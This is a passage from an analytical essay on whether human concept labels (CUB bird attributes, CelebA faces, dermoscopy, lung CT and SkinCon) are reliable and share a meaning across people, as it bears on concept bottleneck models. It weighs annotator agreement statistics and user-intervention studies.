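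Saralajew and colleagues conclude, more optimistically, that the two sets of labels are "substantially consistent". The accuracies only weakly support this because most labels are "absent". If 20% of the class-level labels and about 25% of the image-level labels are "present", a model that always answered "absent" would score 80% on the first set and about 75% on the second.

The table also casts doubt on their claim that 82% is the ceiling for a model that correctly predicts what each image shows and is graded on class-level labels. On this account, a model can do much better only by using cues to the species to predict concepts that aren't visible in the image. But the 82% comes from comparing the class-level labels with the workers' answers, so it is a ceiling only if those answers are correct. If the vote corrects some of the workers' mistakes, a model that correctly predicts what each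 image shows would match the class-level labels more than 82% of the time. The model trained on image-level labels reached 84.1%, though it may also have used some cues to the species.

The source of the conflicts therefore partly determines how suspicious we should be of the 97% accuracy of Koh and colleagues' models. Some suspicion is justified whatever the source, because no model can see the legs of a swimming duck, and a model that reported red crowns in the invented species would be scored as wrong.

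### Identifying species from the workers' labels

Saralajew and colleagues also tested how well the image-level labels predict the species. They gave classifiers the workers' 112 answers for each photograph, without the photograph. They tried a linear classifier, a small neural network and a method that combines many decision trees.

The neural network did best, naming the right species for 37.5% of the test photographs. Guessing among 200 species would be right 0.5% of the time, so the workers' answers are far from random. When the researchers hid every answer not marked "definitely", accuracy fell considerably, so the uncertain answers must also contain useful information, and deleting them would be a poor way to clean the dataset.

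Class-level labels would make this test trivial, because each species has its own list of 112 values and a classifier could look up the answer.

The standard CBM in the audit identified 73% of species correctly after training on class-level labels, and 58% after training on image-level labels. It would be easy to conclude from the 37.5% result that the extra accuracy can't come from the concepts. Saralajew and colleagues don't go that far, and call 37% the centre of a "reference band" instead of a ceiling. There are good reasons for this:

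- The labels contain mistakes. With more accurate answers, the same 112 concepts might identify more species.
- Each label is 0 or 1. A model that looks at the photograph can use the difference between a faintly grey wing and a plainly grey one, and this is legitimate evidence about the wing.

The test doesn't measure label noise either. Wah and colleagues note that some pairs of species, such as sparrows, are nearly impossible to tell apart by sight, even for expert bird watchers. If two sparrow species have the same 112 features, even perfect labels wouldn't separate them.

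To find out where the extra accuracy comes from, the auditors trained networks to predict only the concepts and measured how well a linear classifier could identify the species from the concept scores. The classifier was right 72% of the time when the network used the whole picture, but only 43% of the time when the network computed each score from a small patch. The lower figure is fairly close to the accuracy that the workers' labels support. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the networks also differ in other ways, but it suggests that much of the species information in a concept score comes from outside the part of the bird that the concept describes.

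### When "white belly" depends on the head

The local network in the audit takes pictures 224 pixels wide. It scores each concept on many overlapping patches, each 33 pixels wide, and keeps the highest score. Researchers can therefore see which patch produced the score for "white belly" and check whether it shows the belly. Limiting each score to a small patch doesn't guarantee that it will.

Saralajew and colleagues trained this network once on class-level labels and once on image-level labels, without giving it the locations of any bird parts. They then checked whether the highest-scoring patch was within about 34 pixels of the point CUB gives for the relevant part. They tested only concepts that were present and that the model had correctly predicted, and only parts that were visible.

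| Part of the bird | Correct location, class-level labels | Correct location, image-level labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The network that learned from class-level labels usually based its scores on the head, even for concepts that describe other parts. This is probably because a bird's head is very useful for identifying its species. If every photograph of a species has the label "white belly", a patch showing a distinctive face predicts the label at least as well as a patch showing the belly, and it still works when the belly is out of view. With image-level labels, some photographs of the species have the label "white belly" and others don't, and the face doesn't help tell them apart.

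The score of 0.80 for the head therefore doesn't show that the network locates concepts well, because a network that placed every concept on the head would also score well on crowns and bills. A stricter test measured how often the highest-scoring patch for a concept such as "black wing" was closer to the wing than to another part with a concept of the same colour, such as the crown. This happened 52% of the time for the network trained on class-level labels and 57% for the one trained on image-level labels, when chance is 50%. Image-level labels help, but neither network is good at finding the right part.

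The researchers also blurred parts of the bird and measured how far the scores for the related concepts fell, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the network trained on class-level labels, blurring the head lowered the scores for head concepts by 0.755 on average, while blurring another part lowered the scores for that part's concepts by only 0.135.

Besides reducing noise in the labels, the majority vote can change what a model learns to detect under a given name. A user who sees a high score for "white belly" will naturally check the bird's belly, though the score may depend mostly on its face. Those who think a concept means what its user takes the name to mean would call this a failure of alignment, however accurate the labels are. It is also a problem for those who believe there are correct labels, because the usual method of reducing noise has made the model less likely to measure the named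 property.

### What one worker per photograph can't show

Disagreements with different causes can produce identical records in CUB. For example, a worker might mark "grey wing" as present for a Western Wood-Pewee and be "definitely" sure, while the class-level label is "absent". The worker may have clicked the wrong box, or evening light may have made a brown wing look grey. The wing may be halfway between the two colours, or the worker may use "grey" more broadly than most people do. The individual bird may even be greyer than other pewees.

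More photographs of the species don't solve this problem, because they show different birds in different light, and different workers usually judged them. Wah and colleagues hoped that releasing answers from several workers per image would encourage research on how to combine annotations and how reliable they are. CUB allows such research for the locations of body parts but not for the attributes.

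The existing labels could still give a rough estimate of the error rate. American Crows are black all over and the sexes look alike, so if a worker marks a crow's wing brown, the cause is probably a slip or strange lighting. A researcher could compare how often "definitely" answers conflict for crows and for pewees. A much higher rate for pewees would suggest that their in-between colours cause additional disagreement, but it wouldn't prove this, because pewees also vary in age and feather wear.

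### What relabelling could show

Relabelling some of the photographs would be more informative. Suppose five workers answer the same questions about the same photograph, then do so again a month later, and the form includes a "can't see" option. The causes should leave different patterns:

| Cause of the original conflict | Expected pattern in the new answers |
| --- | --- |
| The bird differs from most of its species | All five workers agree with one another, and disagree with the class-level label, both times |
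| The part is out of view | Most workers choose "can't see" |
| The original worker made a slip | The new workers agree with the class-level label |
| The colour is a borderline case | The workers are divided, and some change their answers |
| The workers read the name differently | The workers are divided in the same way both times, and on similar birds |

Some of these patterns would overlap. If evening light made a brown wing look grey, all five workers might call it grey, just as they might for an unusual bird whose wing really was grey. A second photograph of the same bird in better light would help distinguish these cases. People can also have stable but different cut-offs for "grey", which would look much like different readings of the name. Researchers could tell the two apart by showing each worker a row of colour chips from grey to brown. Workers with different cut-offs would switch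 from "grey" to "not grey" at different chips. Workers who agreed about the chips but still disagreed about a patterned wing would probably differ over how much of the wing has to be grey.

Collins, Raman and colleagues have collected graded labels for some CUB photographs in a dataset called CUB-S. A study of the kind described here would also need to identify each worker and repeat the questions. It could cover only part of the dataset. With 500 photographs, 28 questions, five workers and two sessions, it would require 140,000 answers, less than half of the roughly 330,000 in the original CUB.

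## Whether expertise, clear images and written definitions remove disagreement

Each CUB label comes from only one worker, but researchers have collected several people's answers about each image in sets of faces, skin lesions and lung scans. The concepts in those sets include "pointy nose" and "irregular globules", which raise much the same question as "grey wing".

Each explanation of disagreement predicts something different when the annotators, the images or the instructions change:

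| What changes | If disagreement is error | If the concept is vague | If people mean different things |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More skilled or careful people label the images | Disagreement shrinks | It shrinks on clear cases and persists on borderline ones | It shrinks only if they learned the same meaning |
| The images are clearer | It shrinks | It persists | It persists |
| Annotators have a written definition | Slips remain | It shrinks if the definition adds a boundary | It shrinks |
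| The same person answers again | Slips rarely recur | Answers change on borderline cases | Answers stay the same |
| The same two people label many images | They differ in no particular direction | They differ in no particular direction | They keep differing in the same direction |

Real annotators can differ for all of these reasons at once. In the last two rows, annotators who use different cut-offs for "grey" would look like annotators who understand the word differently. None of these tests would reveal a mistake that every annotator makes.

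### Two annotators and a thousand faces

CelebA, a dataset from 2015, contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities, each labeled with 40 true-or-false attributes. Its creators say only that a professional company supplied the labels. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), Wu, Bezold and colleagues had two people independently label all 40 attributes in 1,000 of the photographs.

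The two annotators disagreed about eyeglasses in only three photographs, and in all three the glasses were on top of the person's head. Most of their 14 disagreements about hats involved scarves, visors and the like. A sentence of instructions would probably settle these cases. But they disagreed about high cheekbones in 512 photographs, pointy noses in 490 and oval faces in 466, about as often as if they had tossed coins. They reached 95% agreement on only 12 of the 40 attributes.

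Those 12 attributes are not all equally reliable. Wu and colleagues report raw agreement, which can be high by chance when an attribute is rare. The annotators disagreed about "bald" in 18 photographs and "mouth slightly open" in 17. If each annotator marked about 2% of the faces as bald and 60% as having a slightly open mouth, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.54 for "bald" and 0.96 for "mouth slightly open".

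Wu and colleagues also found 5,068 pairs of photographs in which the same picture of a face appears twice, perhaps with different brightness. They counted how often the original CelebA labels conflicted within a pair and divided this by the number of conflicts that random labels would produce. One minus that ratio is a kappa, so the two tests can go side by side:

| Attribute | Disagreements between the two new annotators, out of 1,000 | Kappa between the original labels of duplicate faces |
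| --- | --- | --- |
| High cheekbones | 512 | 0.86 |
| Pointy nose | 490 | 0.58 |
| Oval face | 466 | 0.71 |
| Arched eyebrows | 406 | 0.81 |
| Mouth slightly open | 17 | 0.93 |
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 0.98 |

The row for high cheekbones shows that whoever labelled CelebA usually gave two copies of a face the same answer, but two new people looking at the same faces agreed no more often than they would by chance. Carelessness would have made the original labels inconsistent too. It seems more likely that the company applied a fairly steady standard and that at least one of the new annotators applied a different one.

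This is not conclusive, because nobody outside the company knows whether one person labelled both copies. Wu and colleagues also don't report how often each new annotator answered "yes". Two annotators could agree on which of any two faces had higher cheekbones and still disagree about 500 faces, if one answered "yes" for 70% of the faces and the other for only 20%, all of them among the first annotator's 70%. To agree on the labels, they would need a common cut-off rather than more skill.

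*A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) estimates that at least a third of the dataset's images have one or more incorrect labels. Each image has 40 labels, so an independent error rate of only 1% per label would be enough to affect a third of the images. The study also concludes that inconsistent labelling makes several attributes impossible to predict reliably. This is a more serious problem, and it isn't obvious what a corrected label for those attributes would be.

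### Defining an open mouth

Wu and colleagues then studied "mouth slightly open" more closely. Two people checked about 500 photographs that CelebA labels as showing an open mouth and about 500 that it doesn't, and discussed any they disagreed on. They rejected 21% of the "not open" labels but less than 2% of the "open" ones.

Wu and colleagues treat these as errors in CelebA. But careless errors would probably be split more evenly between the two labels, so the company may have required a wider opening than the two annotators did. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) classifies CelebA attributes as objective or subjective. It takes this mismatch as support for classifying "mouth slightly open" as subjective, even though Wu and colleagues' two annotators agreed closely with each other.

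Wu and colleagues wrote a detailed definition to relabel the attribute. It counts a mouth as open if there is a glass, a cigarette or a straw between the lips, even if the rest of the lips are touching. They relabelled 30% of the dataset by hand and used classifiers, with manual audits, for the rest. The share of mouths labelled open rose from 48.3% to 63.4%. Hidden mouths explain little of this increase, because Wu and colleagues found only 797 photographs in which they couldn't see enough of the mouth to decide.

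They trained four kinds of network on each set of labels, with these results:

| Training labels | Accuracy on the original labels | Accuracy on the new labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | about 94% | 85–86% |
| New | 85–86% | about 95% |

Each network predicted the kind of labels it was trained on well and the other kind much worse. Wu and colleagues conclude that the new labels are better, partly because of the extra percentage point. Their heat maps are more persuasive evidence, showing that a network trained on the new labels relied mainly on the mouth, while the same kind of network trained on the original labels did not clearly focus there. Labels for an open mouth are probably flawed if a network can predict them without concentrating on the mouth.

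But the heat maps don't show that the definition matches what people mean by "mouth slightly open". Many people would probably say that someone with a cigarette between closed lips has a closed mouth. The labels also changed after the annotators got the definition, but the study doesn't compare their agreement before and after, so it doesn't show that disagreement fell.

A definition can produce agreement by replacing the everyday concept with one that is easier to apply. Suppose researchers defined an open mouth as one with visible teeth. Annotators would agree almost perfectly because teeth are easy to see, but the definition would exclude anyone whose lips are parted without showing teeth. If agreement rises after annotators receive a definition, researchers still need to check whether people who haven't read it would accept the new labels.

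### Specialists and textbook examples

Dermatologists examine moles with a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light, and have a large vocabulary for what they see. Liopyris, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues, in *Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features*, tested agreement on 31 features from a consensus list published in 2016. They asked leading specialists to send sharp pictures in which they had "absolute confidence" that a feature was present. Twenty specialists, each with more than ten years' experience, then labelled 248 of these pictures, with five people labelling each one. Nobody gave them definitions or told them the diagnosis.

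If poor pictures and lack of skill caused most disagreement, very little should have remained. Here are some of the results, for the pictures that someone had submitted as examples of each feature:

| Feature | Raw agreement | Gwet's AC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peppering | 92% | 0.91 |
| Shiny white streaks | 90% | 0.89 |
| Typical pigment network | 86% | 0.83 |
| Irregular dots | 60% | 0.28 |
| Delicate pigment network | 48% | −0.03 |
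| Regular globules | 46% | −0.03 |
| Broadened pigment network | 38% | −0.19 |

Gwet's AC is an alternative to kappa for features that are nearly always present or nearly always absent. The figures for peppering fit specialists who marked it present 96% of the time. Kappa then sets chance agreement at 0.96² + 0.04², or 92.3%, so an observed agreement of 92% gives a kappa of −0.04. Gwet's AC uses 2 × 0.96 × 0.04, or 7.7%, which gives:

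(0.92 − 0.077) / (1 − 0.077) = 0.91

Kappa rates the specialists' near-unanimous agreement as close to chance. Gwet's AC avoids this problem, but a high value here shows only that few specialists dissented, because these pictures don't test how well they would recognise that peppering was absent.

Only eight of the 31 features reached what Liopyris and colleagues call excellent agreement, an AC above 0.75. Much of the disagreement was about subtypes. Merging typical, atypical, delicate and broadened networks into one category raised agreement to 100%, because every specialist saw a network in these pictures even though they disagreed on how to describe it.

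Merging categories always makes agreement easier, since two people who choose different subtypes then count as agreeing. Still, words like "delicate", "broadened" and "irregular" come in degrees, so someone who thinks that many concepts lack sharp boundaries would expect people to disagree about them. Specialists from different hospitals might also have learned different definitions. Liopyris and colleagues mention ambiguous definitions, differences in perception and features that often occur together as possible causes. Nobody labelled a picture twice or with a definition, so the study's data can't separate these causes. Merging also wasn't enough for every feature. Agreement on dots was only 61% even after regular and irregular dots became one category.

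Agreement was also modest on less carefully chosen pictures. In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*, Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues (2022) had five dermatologists label 200 lesions from one hospital's database. Kappa ranged from 0.55 for shiny white streaks to 0.05 for structureless brown areas. It was only 0.23 for prominent skin markings and 0.18 for blue-black pigmentation, although Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues consider both features well defined. They don't say whether the dermatologists had the definitions in front of them.

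### What experience and training change

*Interobserver agreement on line-field confocal optical coherence tomography image markers* compares three experienced evaluators with three novices on ten markers in magnified images of skin. The experienced evaluators agreed with each other more than the novices did on every marker. For lobules, kappa was 0.77 among the experienced evaluators and 0.63 among the novices, and for severe dysplasia (very abnormal cells) it was 0.49 and 0.41. With three people in each group, the differences are uncertain.

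Both the more experienced and the less experienced group agreed most about lobules, so experience didn't change which markers were easiest. Among all six evaluators, kappa was close to zero for whether the boundary between the outer and inner layers of the skin was "well-defined" or "interrupted". The two groups differed most on this boundary, so some of the disagreement came from inexperience.

Kentley, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*, offer a larger comparison. They reused Liopyris and colleagues' 248 pictures but merged the features into broader groups and kept six of them. Users of a smartphone app, few of them dermatologists, learned each feature from a tutorial and from pictures on which the original specialists had mostly agreed. The researchers then discarded users who got fewer than 83% of a set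 of check pictures right. They also recruited seven dermatologists to answer the same questions in the app. These are the median values of kappa between pairs of people:

| Feature | Original specialists | App users | Dermatologists using the app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dots | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Globules | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Lines | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Network structures | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
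| Regression structures | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Vessels | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The app users agreed with one another about as well as the specialists did, and considerably better about dots. This suggests that brief training on shared examples can produce as much agreement as ten years of separate practice, though the comparison favours the app users because the researchers removed the weakest of them.

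The dermatologists in the app answered a simpler question than the original specialists, who had chosen from all 31 features. Agreement rose for dots and network structures, fell for lines and hardly changed for vessels. The people and the task both changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the simpler question.

In all three groups, people agreed most about vessels, and no group had a kappa above 0.53 for dots or globules. If lack of skill were the main cause of disagreement, kappa should have varied more between groups than between features. Something about dots and globules seems to make them hard to classify, whether a vague boundary, an unclear picture or a confusing name.

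Kentley and colleagues also timed people's answers. Both app users and dermatologists were slowest on the pictures that divided them almost evenly. Someone with a definite but unusual idea of "dots" should be able to answer quickly, so the slow answers suggest that people were unsure about the pictures they disagreed on. Either vague boundaries or features too faint to see clearly would explain that well.

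### Asking radiologists twice

Asking people to label the same items twice shows how much of their disagreement comes from individuals changing their answers. In *Density homogeneity as a crucial CT indicator*, three radiologists judged whether small lung nodules had an even density, and later judged them again. Kappa was 0.851 between radiologists and 0.926 to 0.951 between each radiologist's first and second answers. The radiologists changed their own answers on 60, 45 and 32 nodules, and disagreed with one another on 179.

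Those counts allow the same kind of test as the answers of McCloskey and Glucksberg's students. If every radiologist had the same probability *p* of answering "even" for a given nodule in both sessions, one radiologist would change their answer with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the three would not all agree with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*), 1.5 times as high.

Each radiologist changed 46 answers on average, so without lasting differences in how they judged nodules, they should have disagreed on about 69. They actually disagreed on 179. Unless they remembered many of their first answers, most of the disagreement came from lasting differences. These could come from different cut-offs for "even", different readings of the term, or one radiologist consistently failing to notice something.

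The three radiologists settled the 179 cases by discussion, classifying 109 nodules as uneven and 70 as even. Every nodule then had a label, but the labels don't show whether the radiologists had corrected mistakes or compromised on borderline cases.

Agreement about the same feature can also differ greatly between studies. For lobulation, rounded bulges at the edge of a nodule, the same three radiologists had a kappa of 0.77. In *Semantic CT features and differentiation model*, another study of lung scans, readers reached only 0.27 for lobulation but 0.89 for cavitation, a hollow inside the nodule. Neither lobulation figure is therefore a fixed measure of how well radiologists agree on that feature. The gap may not come from the readers, because the two studies involved different patients and kappa depends on how common a feature is.

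### When experts miss the same thing

Experts can share a mistake, so more agreement isn't always better. *SkinCon* is a dataset of skin photographs with 48 concepts, such as "plaque" and "erythema" (redness of the skin). A single dermatologist labelled each image, without detailed written explanations because dermatologists already learn these terms in training (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023).

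Daneshjou and colleagues checked the labels in two ways. A second dermatologist who could see the existing labels agreed with 97.6% of the concepts marked present. When two other dermatologists labelled images independently, agreement was 94% overall and 92% for the images from Fitzpatrick 17k, the larger of the two sources. The first check can't reveal concepts that the original annotator missed, and seeing someone else's answer may make people more likely to accept it.

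The second result is hard to judge because Daneshjou and colleagues don't say whether the 92% covers every concept, present or absent, or only concepts that someone marked present. Going by the concept totals they publish, a typical photograph from the larger source has about three of the 48 concepts. If the 92% covers every concept, leaving every box blank would match about 94% of the labels, and kappa would be only about 0.3. If it covers only concepts that someone marked present, agreement was excellent.

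*When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, compared SkinCon labels for the same diseases on light and dark skin. The odds of an "erythema" label were only 0.17 times as high on dark skin, a problem that neither check could have revealed. If 60% of the light-skin photographs of a disease had this label, about 20% of the dark-skin photographs would have it. The labels "papule" and "scale", which don't depend on colour, showed no clear difference.

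The most plausible explanation is that the annotator missed redness (erythema) because it is harder to see on dark skin. Li and colleagues can't say which labels are wrong, and the patients may have differed in other ways. They looked for the missing erythema in captions that other dermatologists had checked for some of the same photographs, but there were too few images to draw a conclusion. Those dermatologists had also seen only the photographs, so they may have missed the same signs.

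Automated checks didn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues tried three methods for finding suspicious labels, all of which rely on a model trained on SkinCon. A simple ranking by how often each disease has the "erythema" label was better than these methods at finding images where the caption mentions erythema but SkinCon omits it. This is probably because the model had learned to omit erythema on dark skin, so the methods didn't flag labels with the same omission.

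Li and colleagues recommend that annotation guidelines describe how erythema looks on dark skin, where it is often violet or dusky instead of red. This would bring the labels closer to what doctors already mean by "erythema", unlike a definition that counts a mouth holding a cigarette as open. Agreement might fall at first if only some annotators learned to recognise erythema on dark skin, even though the labels had improved.

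Annotators may still disagree about a precisely defined term if the photograph lacks the information they need to apply it. Dermatologists call a flat lesion a macule if it is less than 1 cm across and a patch if it is larger, but Daneshjou and colleagues warn that judging size from an image is subjective. Including a ruler in the photograph would probably improve agreement more than a longer definition would.

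### Changing one thing at a time

Few of these studies change only one thing while keeping the images and annotators the same. An experiment that did could separate the three explanations. Suppose 80 people label 300 photographs of birds for "grey wing", knowing only the concept's name. A month later, researchers divide them at random into four groups, and everyone labels the same birds again:

- The first group does exactly what it did before. This shows how often people change their answers without any help.
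- The second group sees sharper photographs of the same birds in better light.
- The third group practises first, with feedback only on birds whose wings are clearly grey or clearly not. This should reduce mistakes without teaching anyone where to draw the line.
- The fourth group receives a written definition that says how much of the wing must be grey but doesn't say where grey ends.

If disagreement is mostly error, it should fall sharply in the second and third groups. If people read the name differently, disagreement should fall most in the fourth. If the boundary of "grey" is vague, people in every group should still disagree about the in-between wings, and those in the first group should often change their own answers about them.

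The researchers should also check which annotator uses the label when two annotators disagree. Suppose Ann and Ben disagree about 40 birds. If Ann says "grey" for 38 of them, she almost certainly has a broader standard than Ben. If Ann says "grey" for 21 and Ben for the other 19, slips or borderline cases are more likely. Testing both with a row of colour chips, as in the proposed relabelling of CUB, would help to show whether Ann has a different cut-off for grey or means something different by the word.

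Researchers could do part of this analysis with existing data such as LIDC-IDRI, a collection of lung scans. Four radiologists independently rated nine characteristics of each nodule of at least 3 mm, according to *Lung Nodule Classification Using Biomarkers, Volumetric Radiomics, and 3D CNNs*. Researchers could check the direction of disagreements if they knew which radiologist had given each rating.

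If the annotators given the definition disagree less, the researchers should take the birds whose labels changed and show them to new people who know only the name "grey wing". If most of them accept the new labels, the definition has probably clarified what "grey wing" already meant. If most reject them, the annotators are agreeing about a different concept.

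## Whether people give the same concept name the same meaning

Even when annotators agree about "grey wing", the person who later reads the name may understand it differently. Psychologists have measured how much people differ over the names of animals, emotions and colours, and two recent studies recorded how people correct a model's predicted concepts.

### Counting the meanings of "finch"

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) estimated how many different meanings people attach to a common noun. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half judged ten animals and the rest judged ten American politicians. Each person received one target word, such as "finch", and saw all 36 pairs of the other nine animals or politicians. For each pair, they chose the one more similar to the target and guessed how many people out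 of 100 would agree. They answered every question twice.

People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, so they weren't choosing at random. Marti and colleagues also report a reliability of 50% between people, ranging from 33% to 62%, which they interpret as two random people being as likely to disagree as to agree. That interpretation can't be quite right, because if a share *p* of people choose the first of two options, two random people agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never below one half. The 33% figure must measure something else, so the clustering is better evidence.

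The clustering method sorts the roughly 90 people who judged each word into groups whose members give similar answers. Nobody fixes the number of groups in advance. Instead, the method balances two considerations:

- **Few groups.** Statisticians compare the starting assumption to a restaurant. Each new customer usually joins an occupied table, and is more likely to join a crowded one, but sometimes takes an empty table. The tenth customer does so with probability 1/10. For 90 people, this produces about five tables on average before anyone's answers come in.
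- **Similar answers within a group.** Members of a group should agree with one another about as often as one person agrees with their own earlier answer, which is 88% of the time.

These settings imply a threshold for "the same meaning". If only two people are compared, and the odds that they belong in the same group start even, each question they agree on multiplies those odds by about 1.76 and each disagreement divides them by about 4.1. They would therefore probably share a group only if they agreed on at least 26 of the 36 questions.

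In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about 105 adjectives, such as "Is a finch smart?". The two experiments gave similar results:

| | Animals | Politicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Groups per word, from similarity judgements | 5–13 | 9–19 |
| Groups per word, from adjectives | 6–11 | 6–16 |
| Probability that two random people share a group (similarity judgements) | 14–70% | 13–33% |

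The abstract's figure of "at least ten to thirty" variants, even for common nouns, is higher than the method's results for some of the animals. The higher figures come from a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they missed. The formula depends heavily on the number of groups with only one member. If there are eight groups, three with one member and one with two, a simple version of the formula gives about 12 groups in the whole population. One more person whose answers were unusual enough to form a new group would raise this to about 17.

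Counting the groups also assumes that people fall into distinct groups. If their ideas of a finch vary gradually, the method will divide a continuous range into groups and count each one as a separate meaning. The probability that two people share a group is more robust because tiny groups hardly affect it, but it still depends on how much agreement the method requires.

### Different ideas about the same animals

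People can judge similarity differently and still give a word the same meaning. One person may say that a penguin is more like a chicken because both are birds, and another that it is more like a whale because both swim in the sea. They would still pick out the same photographs of penguins, and a concept label depends only on which photographs the name applies to.

The two people mean different things by "penguin" if, as some theories hold, a word's meaning depends on its connections to other concepts. If Putnam and Burge are right, the two people may just have different beliefs about the same birds. Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept* points out that the study avoids the debate about what concepts are. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't identify which differences in people's ideas produce the groups.

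The adjectives are more like the concepts in a bottleneck model. Most participants agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but were divided on whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues caution that people may disagree about the meaning of "graceful" rather than about seals. That complicates a study of the word "seal", and the same kind of difference would affect a concept name like "pointy nose".

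The study's most useful finding for developers is that people don't notice these differences. Participants guessed that about two-thirds of others would agree with them, almost regardless of whether the true figure was near 0% or 80%. Their guesses rose only when actual agreement was above 80%. If people are equally overconfident about concept names, a user with an unusual reading of "white wing" will see no reason to look for a definition.

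In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues tried to separate differences in meaning from disagreement about borderline cases. They asked 253 people to adjust cartoon faces to look as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible. Another 684 people then rated a selection of 1,028 faces on sliders for six emotions. When Liu and colleagues combined the sliders into positive and negative scores, people disagreed most about the ambiguous faces, as one would expect. But on the "happy" slider alone, ratings varied more for the plainly happy faces than for the ambiguous ones.

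A blurred boundary between happy and sad can't easily explain this. People may agree that a face is happy and still differ over how happy it has to look to deserve a high rating. Such differences would rarely change a yes-or-no label, but they could affect how a user reads a score of 0.7.

### Red, pink or brown

Most of the standard CUB concepts are colours, and people differ in how they name them. In *Perception of color emotions for single colors in red-green defective observers*, people named 32 colours, including these:

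| Colour shown | Name given | People with normal colour vision | People with red-green deficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saturated red | "red" | 93% | 85% |
| Muted red | "red" | 57% | 46% |
| Muted red | "pink" | 35% | 31% |
| Dark red | "red" | 87% | 50% |
| Dark red | "brown" | under 15% | 31% |
| Muted orange | "orange" | 65% | 35% |
| Muted orange | "brown" | 22% | 23% |
| Dark orange | "brown" | 96% | 96% |

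Two people with normal colour vision would give muted red the same name only about 45% of the time (0.57² + 0.35²). *Delving Deeper Into Color Space* found that English speakers generally agree more about the names of saturated colours than dull ones. This is a problem for a bird dataset because many birds are dull shades of brown, buff or olive.

These figures probably overstate how much people would disagree about concept labels, which record whether a given word is acceptable. The figures come from free naming, which shows only the word that comes to mind first. Someone who calls a muted red "pink" might still answer "yes" if asked whether it is red.

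Some of the variation may also come from differences in people's eyes. According to *NICE*, a computational study of colour categories, speakers of the same language often choose very different best examples of a colour. The cause is uncertain, but *NICE* mentions differences in the eye's pigments and in the cells that detect colour. Two people could therefore mean the same thing by "grey" and apply it to different feathers. A written definition wouldn't help them much, but a colour sample beside the name probably would, because each person would see the sample and the feather with the same eyes.

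### Users who correct a model's concepts

To test whether people give a concept name the same meaning, researchers can show them the name and a picture, ask whether the concept is present, and compare their answers with the dataset's labels. User studies of concept bottleneck models do something fairly close to this.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two experiments with 705 people in total. In one, people decided whether each of ten photographs showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. A group of 86 also saw the model's prediction and six concepts, each marked detected or not detected, and could click any concept to reverse its mark.

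Bogani and colleagues checked the ground truth by hand. Users reversed 33% of the concept values that differed from it and 5% of those that matched it. Thirty of the 86 users never reversed a value, so the other 56 must have reversed about half of the values that differed and about 8% of those that matched.

Users mostly moved concepts in the intended direction, but the 5% of correct values they changed matters because most values were already correct. If the model got one of the six concepts wrong in every photograph, the average user would make 3.3 changes towards the ground truth and 2.5 away from it over ten photographs. Some of those 2.5 changes may reflect a different reading of the concept name. Others may be slips or experiments, since the instructions invited people to click on concepts to see whether the prediction changed.

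Bogani and colleagues also removed many likely sources of disagreement. Users saw a definition of each concept and a picture showing which part of the bird it described. The photographs showed all the relevant parts clearly, and the researchers left out concepts that seemed too subjective, such as the main colour of the body. Even so, when two of the researchers independently labelled the photographs using the same definitions, they agreed on only 90% of values.

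The names themselves are the most revealing part of the study. To make them easier to understand, Bogani and colleagues reworded several:

| Concept in the CUB labels | Name that users saw |
| --- | --- |
| Buff nape | Warm-coloured eyebrow |
| Buff breast | Warm-coloured chest |
| Solid belly | Plain sides |
| Brown crown | Crested head |

Under the definition of "crested head", users had to look for a small tuft or raised group of feathers, which is how beginners misread "crown". "Warm-coloured eyebrow" also names a different part of the bird from the nape, which is the back of the neck. For these two concepts, the model learned from labels for one feature while users judged another.

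People who could change the concepts still did better, identifying 83% of the birds correctly, compared with 73% for people without AI support. One reason may be that the instructions said which species each concept indicated. A user who thought the bird was a Savannah sparrow could turn on "crested head" and move the model towards that answer, whatever the model had learned to detect. Improved accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the user and the model give the concept the same meaning.

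The other experiment asked people to spot fraudulent emails. Its labels came from language models given examples of expert annotations, and here too the names changed, for example from "curiosity" to "update notification". Users reversed 22% of the wrong concept values and 9% of the right ones, and their classifications were no more accurate on emails where they intervened. The two researchers who labelled the emails agreed on only 74% of values. If half of the values were "present", kappa would be about 0.48 for the emails and 0.80 for the birds. The vaguer concepts may explain the worse result, but people were also more familiar with emails than with sparrows, so they may have needed less help.

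Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, studied 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each participant diagnosed ten skin photographs from SkinCon with help from a model that used 22 concepts. Participants could adjust any concept with a slider. Furby and colleagues describe a tutorial and a briefing on how the model works, but no definitions of the concepts.

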